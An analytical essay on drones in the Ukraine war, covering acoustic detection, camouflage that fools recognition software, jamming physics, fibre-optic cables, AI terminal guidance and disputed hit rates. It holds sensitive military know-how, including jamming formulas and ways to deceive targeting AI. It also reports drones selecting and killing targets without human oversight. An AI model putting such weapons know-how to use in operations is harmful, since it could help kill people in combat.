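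Ukraine's acoustic network, Zvook, uses software to locate drones with many cheap sensors. Each station has a microphone, a curved dish and a small computer, and costs about $500. CSIS reports that a station can detect a drone up to 4.8 km away, and that 1.6 per cent of detections are false. When several stations detect the same drone, the network can calculate its position from where their bearings cross. Radar crews can then avoid revealing themselves by keeping their sets off until the network raises an alert.

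Software made this network practical, because people could not listen to hundreds of microphones around the clock. But each station's range still depends on how far the sound carries. With a range of 4.8 km, a station covers about 72 square kilometres, so covering the network's 20,000 square kilometres would require at least 280 stations. Sound also takes 14 seconds to travel 4.8 km, during which a drone flying at 180 km/h moves 700 metres.

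### Zebra trucks and dummy soldiers

Recognition software learns what a truck looks like from labelled photographs, so it can fail to recognise an unusual truck however many pixels the truck fills. In about June 2026, photographs of Russian supply trucks with bold white markings began to appear on social media. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) described two patterns, zebra-like stripes and leaf-like swirls. Russia had tried something similar in 2023, when it laid tyres on the wings of its bombers. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models had difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings.

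Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said the painted trucks no longer resemble the images used to train the software, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026). But he expected any one design to work only briefly. In UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), he said developers would need to retrain the software on thousands of images of painted vehicles.

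Newdick points out that developers could train a drone to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield has them. The paint also makes a truck easier for people to spot, and it may not affect infrared cameras. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) says much depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, and on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature.

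The paint does not seem to have protected the trucks much, although the evidence is thin. A Ukrainian special forces crew that flies Hornets welcomed Russia's painting efforts in NV's *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* (2026). The crew had an obvious reason to belittle a countermeasure, and NV withheld the crew's strike count for security reasons. However, the remark is plausible because the operator watches the video and confirms the target before terminal guidance takes over, and the software keeps its lock even if the driver speeds up or swerves. Paint might hide a truck from an automatic search, but it would not hide it from an operator who was already watching the road.

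Deception matters more when no human checks the target. A spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's government-backed defence innovation platform, told Radio Free Europe that a human always authorises drone strikes. A Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three people. *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, reports that analysis of the wreckage showed the drone had used AI to choose its own target.

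In November 2026, DonPress' *Z-канал показал, как армия рф пытается обмануть украинские дроны* reported that Russian forces had placed dummy air-defence crews along important supply roads. Miller's *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (2026) explained that AI could mistake a mannequin for a soldier and waste ammunition on it. 112.ua's *Russians on the front line set up mannequins* cites an earlier report that Russian troops were using realistic mannequins against ordinary FPV drones, so the method predates the AI and can fool human pilots as well.

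Neither side appears to have published hit rates for painted and unpainted trucks, or a count of the drones wasted on dummies, so the result so far is uncertain, and it may change quickly. Zvook's developers need about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone to retrain their software. If new paint took Ukrainian developers about as long, Russia would have to repaint its trucks every week or two to stay ahead. Moore also saw a risk that developers could spend a lot of time on one pattern and gain very little once another appeared.

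### Why seawater hides submarines

A large missile submarine is about 170 metres long. At 2 km in air, it would span more than 80 pixels of the wide-angle camera, but under water hardly any light from it would reach a camera at that distance.

O'Hanlon used this fact to reject the forecasts of transparent oceans in the 1990s. Electromagnetic waves, which include light, radio and radar, generally penetrate no more than 100 to 200 metres of water, and only blue-green light has a realistic chance of getting beyond about 100 metres. For radio waves in seawater, the depth at which the signal falls to 37 per cent of its original strength is roughly

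depth in metres = 250 / √(frequency in hertz)

The skin depth of seawater, the distance over which a radio wave's amplitude falls to about 37%, is 2.5 cm at 100 megahertz and 2.5 metres at 10 kilohertz. No algorithm can recover a signal that the water has absorbed. Extremely low frequencies reach deeper, but their waves are thousands of kilometres long in air, so they cannot produce a useful image.

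Sound travels much further through water than light or radio waves do, so navies rely mainly on sonar. O'Hanlon's case against a breakthrough in sonar rested on an engineering judgement that the technology was mature. This made it weaker than a case based on physical limits, because an engineering judgement can go out of date. The judgement had held up by 2018. Prominent active sonars, which send out a pulse and detect the echo, often still had ranges of less than 10 km, and submarines were probably becoming quieter faster than sonar was becoming more sensitive. In 2006 a Chinese submarine surfaced within about 8 km of an American aircraft carrier without having been detected.

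### Could AI make the oceans transparent?

In 2020 Roger Bradbury and colleagues at the Australian National University judged that the oceans were likely to become transparent by the 2050s, leaving submarines open to detection. A submarine makes faint sounds, slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field and leaves a wake. AI might detect it by combining many such signals, each too weak to mean much alone, even if light and radar travel no further through water than they do now.

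If n sensors record the same signal and their noise is independent, averaging their readings improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √n. With 2,500 sensors, a signal one tenth as strong as the noise at each sensor would be five times as strong as the noise after averaging. Machine learning could also recognise and remove regular noise, such as that of passing ships. Cheap uncrewed vessels could carry the sensors.

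Sensors have to be close enough to record the signal. A submarine's magnetic disturbance weakens roughly with the cube of distance, so doubling the distance leaves an eighth of the signal. Making up this loss by averaging would require 64 times as many sensors.

False alarms are another difficulty. The Pacific covers about 165 million square kilometres, or 1.65 million squares measuring 10 km on each side. If a system checked every square once a day and was wrong about one empty square in a thousand, it would raise about 1,650 false alarms a day while looking for a few dozen submarines. A navy would also have to act fast on a correct alarm, because even at 5 knots a submarine could be anywhere within about 27,000 square kilometres after ten hours.

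How serious these problems are depends on geography. Russian submarines usually pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic, and Chinese ones have to pass through straits between islands to reach the open Pacific. A navy can concentrate its sensors in such places, and better algorithms should help there first. A missile submarine in the open ocean can stay far from the navy's sensors, and layers of water at different temperatures bend sound away from some areas. An enemy can also cut the cables that connect seabed sensors.

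AI is therefore more likely to make some straits dangerous for submarines than to reveal submarines across whole oceans, at least until navies can afford enormous numbers of sensors. O'Hanlon's argument about light and radar should still hold in 2040, however AI develops. The sonar forecast should be revised regularly, because it depends on how many sensors navies deploy, how quiet submarines become and how well software separates submarine noise from background noise.

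## The radio link and jamming

An FPV drone has to send its camera picture to the pilot and receive the pilot's commands. Most FPV drones of 2024 and 2025 did both by radio. Jajcay reports that the Ukrainian ones had no compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation, to keep costs down. A drone that lost its radio link had nothing on board to take over the flight.

### Distance, obstacles and shared frequencies

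A radio signal spreads out, so in open space its power falls with the square of the distance. A drone 10 km away receives a hundredth of the power it would receive at 1 km. The loss is worse near the ground, because waves reflected off the ground partly cancel the direct ones. In the usual textbook formula for long links between low antennas, received power falls with the fourth power of distance and rises with the square of each antenna's height. A drone that descends from 40 metres to 10 while staying the same distance from the pilot would receive only a sixteenth as much power.

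The two antennas also need a clear line between them. *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (Warrington, 2022) lists this first among the basic rules of electronic warfare. Suppose a pilot's antenna stands on a 15-metre mast 10 km from a target, and a 25-metre building stands 200 metres in front of the target. The drone loses its direct line to the antenna when it drops below about 25 metres behind the building. Some signal bends round the building's edges, so the link may fade before it fails.

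Jajcay's team sometimes could not attack a target because it was behind a hill or a tall building. In other cases the pilot would climb, point the drone at the target and hope that momentum would carry it there after the link failed. A drone diving at 90 km/h takes a second to cover the last 25 metres, while a truck travelling at 36 km/h moves 10 metres. Doorways and basement entrances don't move, but they are small, and Jajcay found them much harder to hit this way.

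Pilots also have to share frequencies. In busy parts of the front, up to a dozen of the drone teams Jajcay describes competed for a handful of channels, and a team sometimes waited half an hour for one. Two drones on the same channel usually meant a crash, and Russian drones used the same frequencies. If there were six channels and each sortie occupied one for 15 minutes, the teams could fly at most 24 sorties an hour in total. Extra drones and pilots would not raise that number, though radios that use the spectrum more efficiently would.

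### Why a nearby jammer has the advantage

A jammer does not have to block the pilot's signal. It only has to transmit enough noise on the same frequency to drown the signal at the drone's receiver. In open space, the ratio of jamming to signal there is

J/S = (jammer's power / pilot's power) × (distance to pilot / distance to jammer)²

Power here means power sent towards the drone, so a transmitter counts as stronger if its antenna concentrates the beam. The pilot's signal "burns through" the noise and the link works when the ratio is well below one, but an ordinary radio link fails when the ratio is well above one.

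If a pilot is 10 km from the target and a jammer beside the target transmits with a hundredth of the pilot's power, the two signals are equally strong when the drone is about 900 metres from the target. At 100 metres, the jammer's signal is almost 100 times as strong as the pilot's. If the pilot were 20 km away, the signals would be equal at 1.8 km, so the same jammer would protect four times the area. A drone is therefore easier to jam the farther it flies from its pilot, unless a relay brings the transmitter closer.

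The advantage applies mainly to the control link. The video travels to a receiver near the pilot, which is about as far from a jammer beside the target as it is from the drone. But losing either link is usually enough to stop an attack. In Ukrinform's *Robert “Magyar” Browdy* (2024), Robert Brovdi, then commander of a Ukrainian drone regiment, described how his crews watched intercepted video from Russian FPV drones and then jammed the control signal to bring the drones down.

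What a small drone can carry limits several defences against jamming. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) finds that a drone's battery restricts how far it can raise its transmitting power. Antenna arrays can cancel noise from one direction, but the survey considers them too big, heavy and power-hungry for small multirotors. It rates spreading the signal over many frequencies as highly suitable because the equipment is light, but Jajcay rarely saw such radios. A pilot on the ground can use a stronger transmitter or a taller mast, but Brovdi calls antennas on 15-metre masts an easy target, and destroying one can stop a crew from flying for hours or days.

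Jammers have become smaller and more common. Armies once reserved them for their most valuable equipment, but by late 2024 they were common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles, according to *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a Reuters report in The Christian Science Monitor. RUSI's *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations* reports that company-sized units in Ukraine now have electronic warfare capabilities. It adds that software can tailor the jamming signal to its target, which reduces the power a jammer needs.

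Jamming also disrupts the drones of the side that uses it, because they often use the same frequencies. Jajcay's team sometimes could not take off for several hours while Ukrainian jammers were on. Infantry with portable jammers switched them on whenever they heard a drone, without waiting to learn whose it was. *The latest in the battle of jamming with electronic beams* (RUSI, 2023) reports that RUSI had described "serious electronic fratricide" as early as November 2022. An army that jams all the time protects its trenches but cannot use most of its own radio-controlled drones.

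### One team's record

Jajcay kept statistics on the team's sorties in 2024 and 2025, in one of the hottest sectors of the front in the Donbas.

| Outcome | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Fault prevented take-off | about 25% | drones |
| Hit the intended target and exploded | 43% | sorties flown |
| Lost to enemy jamming | 31% | sorties flown |
| Hit the target but did not explode | about 10% | sorties flown |
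| Lost to own side's jamming, without warning | about 3% | sorties flown |
| Lost to interference from another drone | at least 3% | sorties flown |
| Hit and exploded, counting declined missions | 20–30% | sorties flown plus missions declined |

The outcomes given for flown sorties add up to about 90 per cent if they don't overlap. The remaining tenth covers every other failure, including flat batteries, collisions with trees and power lines, and misses. Of every hundred sorties flown, 57 failed, and jamming and interference together accounted for 37 of those failures, or about two thirds.

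The last row also implies that the team declined between 30 and 53 per cent of requests, since it scored 43 hits per hundred flights but only 20 to 30 per hundred requests. Jajcay gives weather, technical problems and electronic interference as the reasons, but not how many missions each one stopped.

These are one team's figures, and Jajcay does not give the number of sorties. With 100 sorties, the 43 per cent would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points from chance alone; with 400, about 5 points. The team's commanders also raised its losses by sometimes insisting on flights when enemy jammers were almost certainly on. Some of the losses blamed on jamming may have had other causes, because a pilot whose screen goes blank cannot always tell a jammer from a hill or a broken transmitter, and Jajcay names radio faults as the most common defect in the drones. A tenth of sorties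 also seems a small share for all other failures, given that even experienced pilots "routinely" missed.

### What removing jamming would have achieved

Enemy and friendly jamming together brought down about 34 per cent of sorties, which leaves 66 per cent that jamming did not stop. The hit rate among those was

0.43 / (1 − 0.31 − 0.03) = 0.43 / 0.66 ≈ 65%

The 65 per cent figure is an estimate of the team's hit rate if nobody had jammed its drones and nothing else had changed. This assumes that the jammed sorties would have hit as often as the rest. The rate could have been anywhere from 43 per cent, if none of the jammed sorties would have hit, to 77 per cent, if all of them would have. It would plausibly have been somewhat below 65 per cent, because armies tend to put jammers near the targets they also protect best in other ways.

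Removing jamming would thus have multiplied the team's hits per flight by about 1.5. Hits per flight would double where jamming stops half of all sorties, and rise tenfold where it stops nine in ten. Hits per request could increase by more than hits per flight. Suppose a quarter of requests led to hits and jamming caused half of the refusals. Without jamming, the team would have flown the missions it refused for that reason, and about half of all requests would have led to hits.

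Better manufacturing would have helped about as much. If a quarter of the drones could not take off and all the rest flew, the team scored about 32 hits per hundred drones supplied. If every drone had taken off, that would have risen to 43, and reliable detonators would have added 10 more. Together, the two improvements would have multiplied hits per drone by slightly more than 1.6. Jamming was the team's largest obstacle, and probably its binding constraint once declined missions are included. But a forecaster who looked only at flown sorties would have missed how much the team lost to poor workmanship.

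### Why published hit rates differ

Other hit rates from the same period look lower or less certain than Jajcay's. Brovdi put the effectiveness of FPV drones at 20 to 40 per cent on both sides, depending on the unit, and used 22 per cent in an example. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that the hit rate for most FPV units had fallen to 30 to 50 per cent, and could be as low as 10 per cent for new pilots. The official named jamming as the main problem. In a February 2025 study of the third year of the war, RUSI estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their target.

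| Source | Rate | What counts as success | Out of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jajcay | 43% | hit the intended target and exploded | sorties flown |
| Jajcay | 20–30% | the same | sorties flown plus missions declined |
| Brovdi, December 2024 | 20–40% | hit with a record to prove it | drones used, apparently |
| Official quoted by Reuters, July 2024 | 30–50% | struck the target | not stated |
| RUSI, February 2025 | 20–40% | reached the target | drones, without further detail |

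Much of the disagreement between the estimates could come from how success is counted. Jajcay's team has a success rate of 53 per cent if duds count as hits, 43 per cent if they don't, about 32 per cent per drone supplied, and 20 to 30 per cent per mission requested. That range covers nearly all the other estimates except the one for new pilots, even though the skill, equipment and jamming are the same in each figure.

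Brovdi counts a strike only when there is a tangible record of it, which probably leaves out some real hits because jamming can destroy the video. Dmytro Vovchuk of NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian maker of drone software, told Reuters that heavy electronic warfare around valuable targets sometimes prevented visual confirmation. Recorded hit rates may therefore be too low where jamming is strongest.

According to Brovdi, some pilots, by contrast, overstate their hit rates because those who admit to missing may be sent for retraining or, at worst, to the infantry. He also complained that the state kept buying obsolete drones, which lowered the hit rates of the pilots who received them. The low rate for new pilots suggests that skill also matters a good deal, so a unit's hit rate can fall during a rapid expansion even if the enemy adds no jammers.

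The same problem affects claims about AI. The official who spoke to Reuters predicted that AI-guided FPV drones could reach about 80 per cent, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Ukrainian Military Offers Lessons Learned to NATO Part Three* (2026) reports that strike accuracy has since risen to that level. That is 15 points above the 65 per cent estimated for Jajcay's team without jamming. But if duds count as hits, the team's rate without jamming is 0.53 / 0.66, also about 80 per cent. An AI that only defeated jamming could therefore produce the reported figure if the ministry and the manufacturers count duds as hits.

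### A physical limit that the enemy controls

The usual list of physical limits on a drone includes payload, energy, range and sensing but omits jamming, which is just as firmly based on physics. In 2000, O'Hanlon graded radio communication and radio-frequency weapons separately. Separate grades could not show how many drones would get through, because that depends on how well one side's radios work against the other side's jammers.

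Jamming changes faster than the other limits. A battery's specific energy rises by a few per cent a year, and no enemy can reduce it. Euromaidan Press dates the use of electronic warfare against drones to 2023, and by the following year jamming was the main reason that FPV drones missed. Jamming still mattered in May 2026, when Brovdi, by then in charge of Ukraine's drone forces, said that Russian assault groups were setting up several portable jammers at their positions, which made their infantry harder to hit (Ukrainska Pravda, *Russia copies Ukraine's drone force model and boosts UAV numbers on front*, 2026). Ukraine benefits from jamming too. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days without firing shot* reports that one unit downed about 37 drones a day, but not how many got past it, so the unit's success rate is unknown.

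Jamming the radio link also has no effect on a drone that doesn't need one. Jamming is therefore best described as a physical limit on remote control by radio, and the enemy decides how severe that limit is. Before the war, a forecaster could have worked out that a weak transmitter near the target can defeat a strong one far away, and that hit rates would fall as jammers spread. But the forecaster could not have used the formula to predict when this would happen or how many jammers Russia would build.

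Someone who forecasts from AI trends has a better case on jamming than on range or payload, because software that steers the drone over the last kilometre removes the need for a radio link where the jammer is strongest. The gain is still limited, and for Jajcay's team the limit was roughly 1.5 times as many hits per flight. A fibre-optic cable removes the same weakness without any AI. By September 2026, fibre-optic drones made up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*).

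## Fibre-optic cable and on-board AI as answers to jamming

Fibre-optic cable and on-board software both address the jamming of radio links, often on similar small quadcopters, so comparing them is the closest thing in this war to a direct test of the two forecasting methods. If drones mainly lacked intelligence, armies should have dropped the cable once the software worked. But if the main problem was an unreliable link, either remedy should have helped, and armies should have adopted whichever came first.

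### What the cable gains and costs

The cable is a glass fibre that unwinds from a reel on the drone, so the drone does not have to drag it. Commands and video travel through the glass as pulses of light. The pilot keeps a clear picture behind a hill or a metre above the ground, where a radio link fades. The drone needs no radio channel, so friendly jammers can stay on while it flies.

It also gives off no radio signal for the enemy to detect. NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, warned in November that Russian forces were using more cable-controlled Molniya drones. He described them as hard to detect and impossible to jam.

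Distance weakens a signal in fibre much less than it weakens radio. Good fibre loses about 4.5 per cent of the light per kilometre, and ordinary communications equipment can work with the 1 per cent that remains after 100 km. Weight is a bigger problem. Standard fibre is a glass thread an eighth of a millimetre thick, with a plastic coating that doubles its width. At the usual densities of glass and plastic, a kilometre weighs about 67 grams.

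| Cable length | Weight without the reel | Light that arrives | Share of a 1.5 kg FPV payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 0.7 kg | 63% | 45% |
| 20 km | 1.3 kg | 40% | 89% |
| 50 km | 3.4 kg | 10% | 223% |
| 100 km | 6.7 kg | 1% | 447% |

A thinner coating on the cable would save some weight, and the drone gets lighter as the cable unwinds. But an ordinary FPV drone carrying 20 km of cable still has almost no capacity left for a warhead. The largest FPV drones could lift 100 km of cable, but their batteries run out after 30 to 50 km. A 100 km reel is useful only on a drone with wings, such as the Molniya.

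The cable limits the total distance a drone can fly, not just the distance to its target. Circling for ten minutes at 60 km/h uses 10 km of cable, so fibre-optic drones are poorly suited to patrolling. They are much better at waiting, because a drone parked beside a road uses no cable. In September 2026 the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal, citing Business Insider, reported that Ukrainian troops increasingly used them for ambushes.

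Cables can also snag on branches and power lines, and glass fibre snaps if it bends too sharply. Neither army appears to have published how many drones it loses this way.

The worse the jamming, the more an army should be willing to pay for a remedy. A remedy lowers the cost per hit if it raises the number of hits by a larger proportion than it raises the price of the drone. Without jamming, Jajcay's team would have scored roughly 1.5 times as many hits per flight, so a complete remedy would have been worth up to about $250 on a $500 drone, or about $17 per kilometre for a 15 km cable. Where jamming stops nine drones in ten, a complete remedy would be worth up to nine times the price of the drone.

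Supply could be a tighter limit than price. A million drones with 15 km of cable each would use 15 million km of fibre, which normally cannot be reused. Safronov (2026) reports in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* that Jiangxi Guangbo Optoelectronic Technology is selling 100 km reels on the Russian market. An army that relies on imported fibre to avoid jamming is vulnerable to changes in its supplier's export policy.

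### How the cable spread

Wire-guided munitions have existed for decades, as Stepanenko (2025) points out in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a report for the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. Russian developers worked on fibre-optic cable and machine vision at the same time, and Stepanenko thinks they probably hoped to gain an advantage without waiting for the software to mature. Their fibre-optic drones began to cause Ukraine serious trouble in mid-2024, and a year later Ukraine was still racing to match Russian production.

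Ukraine has since adopted the cable on a large scale. The rise to 70 per cent that Vivdych reports covers only the National Guard, and other Ukrainian forces may use a different mix. But the rise happened while AI guidance was also becoming common, so the Guard did not treat the cable as a stopgap.

Heavy bomber drones now use cables too, according to a Russian air-defence officer quoted in the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta in June 2026. The officer put the chance of jamming one at "50-50", which is hard to explain if the cable is its only link. Some may also use satellite navigation or a backup radio. The officer added that Russian troops also attack these drones with FPV drones, anti-aircraft guns and machine guns, which a cable does not protect against.

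In November 2026 Ukrinform reported that the National Guard's drone units were hitting targets twice as often as before and destroying them more than four times as often. If both figures cover the same targets, the share of hits that destroyed something at least doubled. The clear picture sent through fibre-optic cable could have helped pilots strike weak points, but larger warheads, more repeat attacks or a change in counting could also explain the increase.

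### How terminal guidance works

With terminal guidance, the drone keeps its radio but can finish the attack without it. In the systems CSIS describes, the pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the video and locks onto it. One algorithm then follows the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone. If the link survives, the pilot can still make small corrections. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* reports that the software covers a distance of 100 to 1,000 metres.

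Following the target matters over such a distance, because a truck at 36 km/h moves 400 metres in the time a drone at 90 km/h takes to fly a kilometre.

The drone has to lock on before the jammer cuts its link to the pilot. According to CSIS, portable Russian jammers protect valuable equipment out to about 200 or 300 metres, while recognition software works from an average of 1 km in combat. This comfortable margin shrinks as the pilot gets further away, because the jammer then reaches further. Against a jammer with a hundredth of the pilot's transmitting power, a lock from 1 km would be just early enough if the pilot were 10 km from the target, and too late at 20 km.

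Software for the final approach also can't help a drone that jamming stops earlier in its flight. According to Stepanenko, the head of a Ukrainian drone company said in 2024 that Russian jammers stood along the front line rather than near the targets, so drones were losing contact soon after launch. One widely used Ukrainian module has a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed the jamming. An ordinary autopilot can do that, so some of the gains from an "AI module" may have little to do with AI.

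| Obstacle | Cable | Terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Jammer beside the target | removes it | removes it if the drone locks on early enough |
| Jammers near the front line | removes it | little help without an autopilot |
| Hill or building that blocks the signal | removes it unless the cable snags | helps after lock-on |
| Too few radio channels | removes it | little help |
| Inexperienced pilot | clearer picture | steers the last part of the attack |
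| Target 150 km away | cable too heavy for a small drone | helps if something else brings the drone near the target |

CSIS found that the on-board software would probably hit a tank but not necessarily a vulnerable part of it. A skilled pilot guiding the drone over fibre-optic cable can choose which part to hit.

### Where the 80 per cent came from

In July 2024, Max Makarchuk, the official who led work on AI at Brave1, told Reuters that AI-guided FPV drones could hit about 80 per cent of the time. He estimated that a simple targeting system would add about $150 to the price of a drone. His forecast seemed to have come true eight months later, when CSIS published its estimate of a rise in hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

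The CSIS figures come from interviews rather than sortie logs. Several interviewees from military organisations and companies agreed on them, which is better evidence than one company's marketing, but they could all have been repeating the same estimate.

The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. Operators told CSIS that most cheap FPV missions had a success rate of 10 to 15 per cent, while highly skilled pilots managed 30 to 50 per cent. A rate of 70 to 80 per cent is 1.4 to 2.7 times the skilled pilots' rate. CSIS also reports that units needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The average number needed is one divided by the hit rate, so eight or nine drones implies a rate of 11 or 12 per cent, which is typical of the weaker pilots.

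Much of the reported gain may therefore have come from replacing skill rather than defeating jammers. Removing all jamming would have raised the hit rate of Jajcay's team to about 65 per cent, and a fibre-optic cable could have achieved most of that increase. To get well above 65 per cent, the team would have needed better aim or more reliable drones.

The 80 per cent figure would also overstate the hit rate for all sorties if it counted only drones that had locked on. If 70 drones in a hundred locked on and 80 per cent of those hit, the rate for all sorties would be 56 per cent.

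Developers of the technology claimed 80 per cent, but Euromaidan Press' *Forbes*, a summary of an article in that magazine, reports mixed results in tests by Typhoon, a drone unit of the National Guard. It concludes that human pilots were still better. The Guard later moved most of its drone use to fibre-optic cables. Supply or price may have been the reason, but the choice is consistent with Typhoon's results.

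Forecasts of the total effect went further than the evidence. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, estimated that Ukraine wanted AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, up from about half of one per cent. Breaking Defense wrote that this could easily mean "a twelve-fold increase in killing power". But if half the drones hit 75 per cent of the time and the other half 15 per cent, the average hit rate is 45 per cent, three times the old rate. A twelvefold increase would also require four times as many drones.

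### "Not here yet" in June 2025

Stepanenko found in June 2025 that neither side had used AI drones at scale. Both had trouble with machine vision in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to fibre-optic drones instead. A Ukrainian company commander said units were concentrating on fibre-optic cable.

The failures were quite basic. Footage from January 2024 showed a Lancet-3, a Russian fixed-wing attack drone, locking on to an armoured vehicle and then veering into a pile of debris at the last moment. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw". The manufacturer said it worked normally on fixed-wing drones but only moderately well on the quadcopters used at the front, which had trouble following moving targets and could not recognise a target from 500 metres.

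That last complaint is about the camera as well as the algorithm, because a truck at that distance fills too few pixels of a wide-angle view for even a person to recognise it. CSIS had reported recognition at much longer distances, up to 2 km in the best conditions, and makers of targeting modules claimed hits on vehicles moving at 64 or even 80 km/h. The products may have had different lenses, or the makers may have described their best tests while the manufacturer described an average day.

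CSIS and Stepanenko disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because CSIS estimated how often an AI-guided drone succeeded, while Stepanenko asked how many there were. Even an excellent weapon does not change a war if it makes up only half of one per cent of purchases. Stepanenko also used a stricter definition of AI, which excluded drones that could follow a target but not tell one target from another.

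Fibre-optic cable, the simpler answer to jamming, succeeded first. It went from a novelty to a serious problem for Ukraine within about a year, while developers who had started on machine vision in 2023 were still struggling to make it work. Someone forecasting from AI trends could reply that the software was only late.

### How far AI drones have spread

On-board AI software did improve. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), a pilot from Ukraine's 58th brigade said that a strike 20 km away on what looked like a Russian tank would have been impossible without AI guidance. By January 2026, both sides were fielding drones that could sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack on their own, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), which summarises New York Times reporting.

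Trench Art dates large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 for FPV drones and 2026 for middle-strike drones, and argues that this "largely solved" the jamming problem that had frustrated Jajcay. However, nobody appears to have published a count of AI-guided drones for 2026 or shown whether Ukraine reached Bondar's figure of one half. The National Guard's figures make it unlikely that AI alone had solved the problem at short range, since pilots would then have had little reason to give up payload to carry fibre-optic cable.

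Full autonomy is a separate matter. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that in about mid-2024 Ukrainian forces tested drones near Chasiv Yar that killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. Even if the report is true, one test is weak evidence of ordinary practice two years later. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027.

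### The campaign against Russian supply lines

AI guidance had its best-known success at ranges too long for any cable a small drone can carry. In spring 2026 Ukraine began hunting Russian lorries, fuel tankers and trains far behind the front, largely with Hornet drones. Gwara Media (2026) reports that on 27 May the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a "logistics lockdown" to expand the campaign. By then, according to Trench Art's *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (2026), the Azov corps was launching so many Hornets that they sometimes crossed paths.

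The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks Herald the Start* (2026) reports that on 21 May the Russian-installed governor of occupied Kherson restricted civilian lorries on the main road to Crimea. Russian military bloggers, who had no reason to flatter Ukraine, gave the Hornet most of the credit. They cited its AI and its connection to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, and complained that jamming did not work against the Hornet.

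Counts of the strikes vary with the method used. The institute found footage published in May of strikes on at least 35 lorries and other vehicles, while RSIS cites analysts' assessment of 130 strikes on logistics vehicles for the whole month. Both figures are probably too low, since many strikes never become public.

Neither figure gives a hit rate. Trench Art puts Ukrainian production of middle-strike drones at tens of thousands a year. If Ukraine launched 20,000 a year, or about 1,700 a month, 130 hits would be 8 per cent of launches. The true rate must be higher, because the drones also attack other targets, but the published counts are not enough to calculate how much higher.

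Frontline units report large improvements, but their figures are equally hard to use. A commander in the Omega special forces detachment told NV that the unit now made as many successful strikes in a day as it had in a week. This sevenfold rise could come from a higher hit rate, more launches or both. NV also describes crews launching one Hornet after another from five in the morning, whereas each launch of a scarcer Ukrainian drone had taken days to plan, so more launches must explain a good part of the rise.

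Euromaidan Press does give the number of launches for one trial of a different middle-strike drone, the Ukrainian Bulava. It reports that the drone hit its target in all five launches, despite camouflage and heavy jamming. With only five launches, a drone that hits 55 per cent of the time would still have a 1 in 20 chance of hitting every time.

### Separating AI from everything else that changed

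In *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026), an Azov officer who helped run the campaign said that the basic Hornet was a tactical drone with a range of 50 km. Azov had changed its propulsion and added Starlink and other links, and the modified drone could reach 250 km. Tests began in early winter, and combat use began in about January or February 2026. The officer is a combatant with reason to keep some details secret. The Institute for the Study of War gives the Hornet's range as 150 km, so the officer may have been describing a particular early version.

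The longer range made each hit more valuable. The officer explained that Russia might lose 40 litres of fuel when a car is destroyed close to the front. Further back, a tanker carries several tonnes. Three tonnes is about 3,600 litres, or 90 times as much as the car's 40 litres. By comparison, even the most generous reading of the CSIS figures, a rise from 10 to 80 per cent, increases the number of hits only eightfold. Russia also has to spread its defences over a much larger area at that depth.

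Satellite links let the crew see the road from hundreds of kilometres away, which neither an ordinary radio nor a cable would allow. The crew can then pick a lorry and leave the last approach to the software. According to the officer, the AI can also recognise and attack a target with no operator involved, but Azov's policy is that a person decides. If so, humans stay in control of these strikes because of policy, not because the software needs an operator.

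Ukraine had also been weakening Russian air defences since late 2025. The institute collected visual evidence of at least 107 strikes on Russian air-defence systems and radars between November and May. Each lost radar makes it easier for later drones to reach their targets, whether or not they have AI on board.

SpaceX cut off Russian forces' access to Starlink on 1 February 2026. Russian drone crews had to use more conspicuous antennas, which made them easier to find and kill. But the institute points out that Ukraine's winter counterattacks had begun by 29 January, and describes the cut-off as a catalyst rather than the main cause.

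| Change | Main effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Modified drones | reach more valuable, less protected targets | from 50 km to 250 km, according to an Azov officer |
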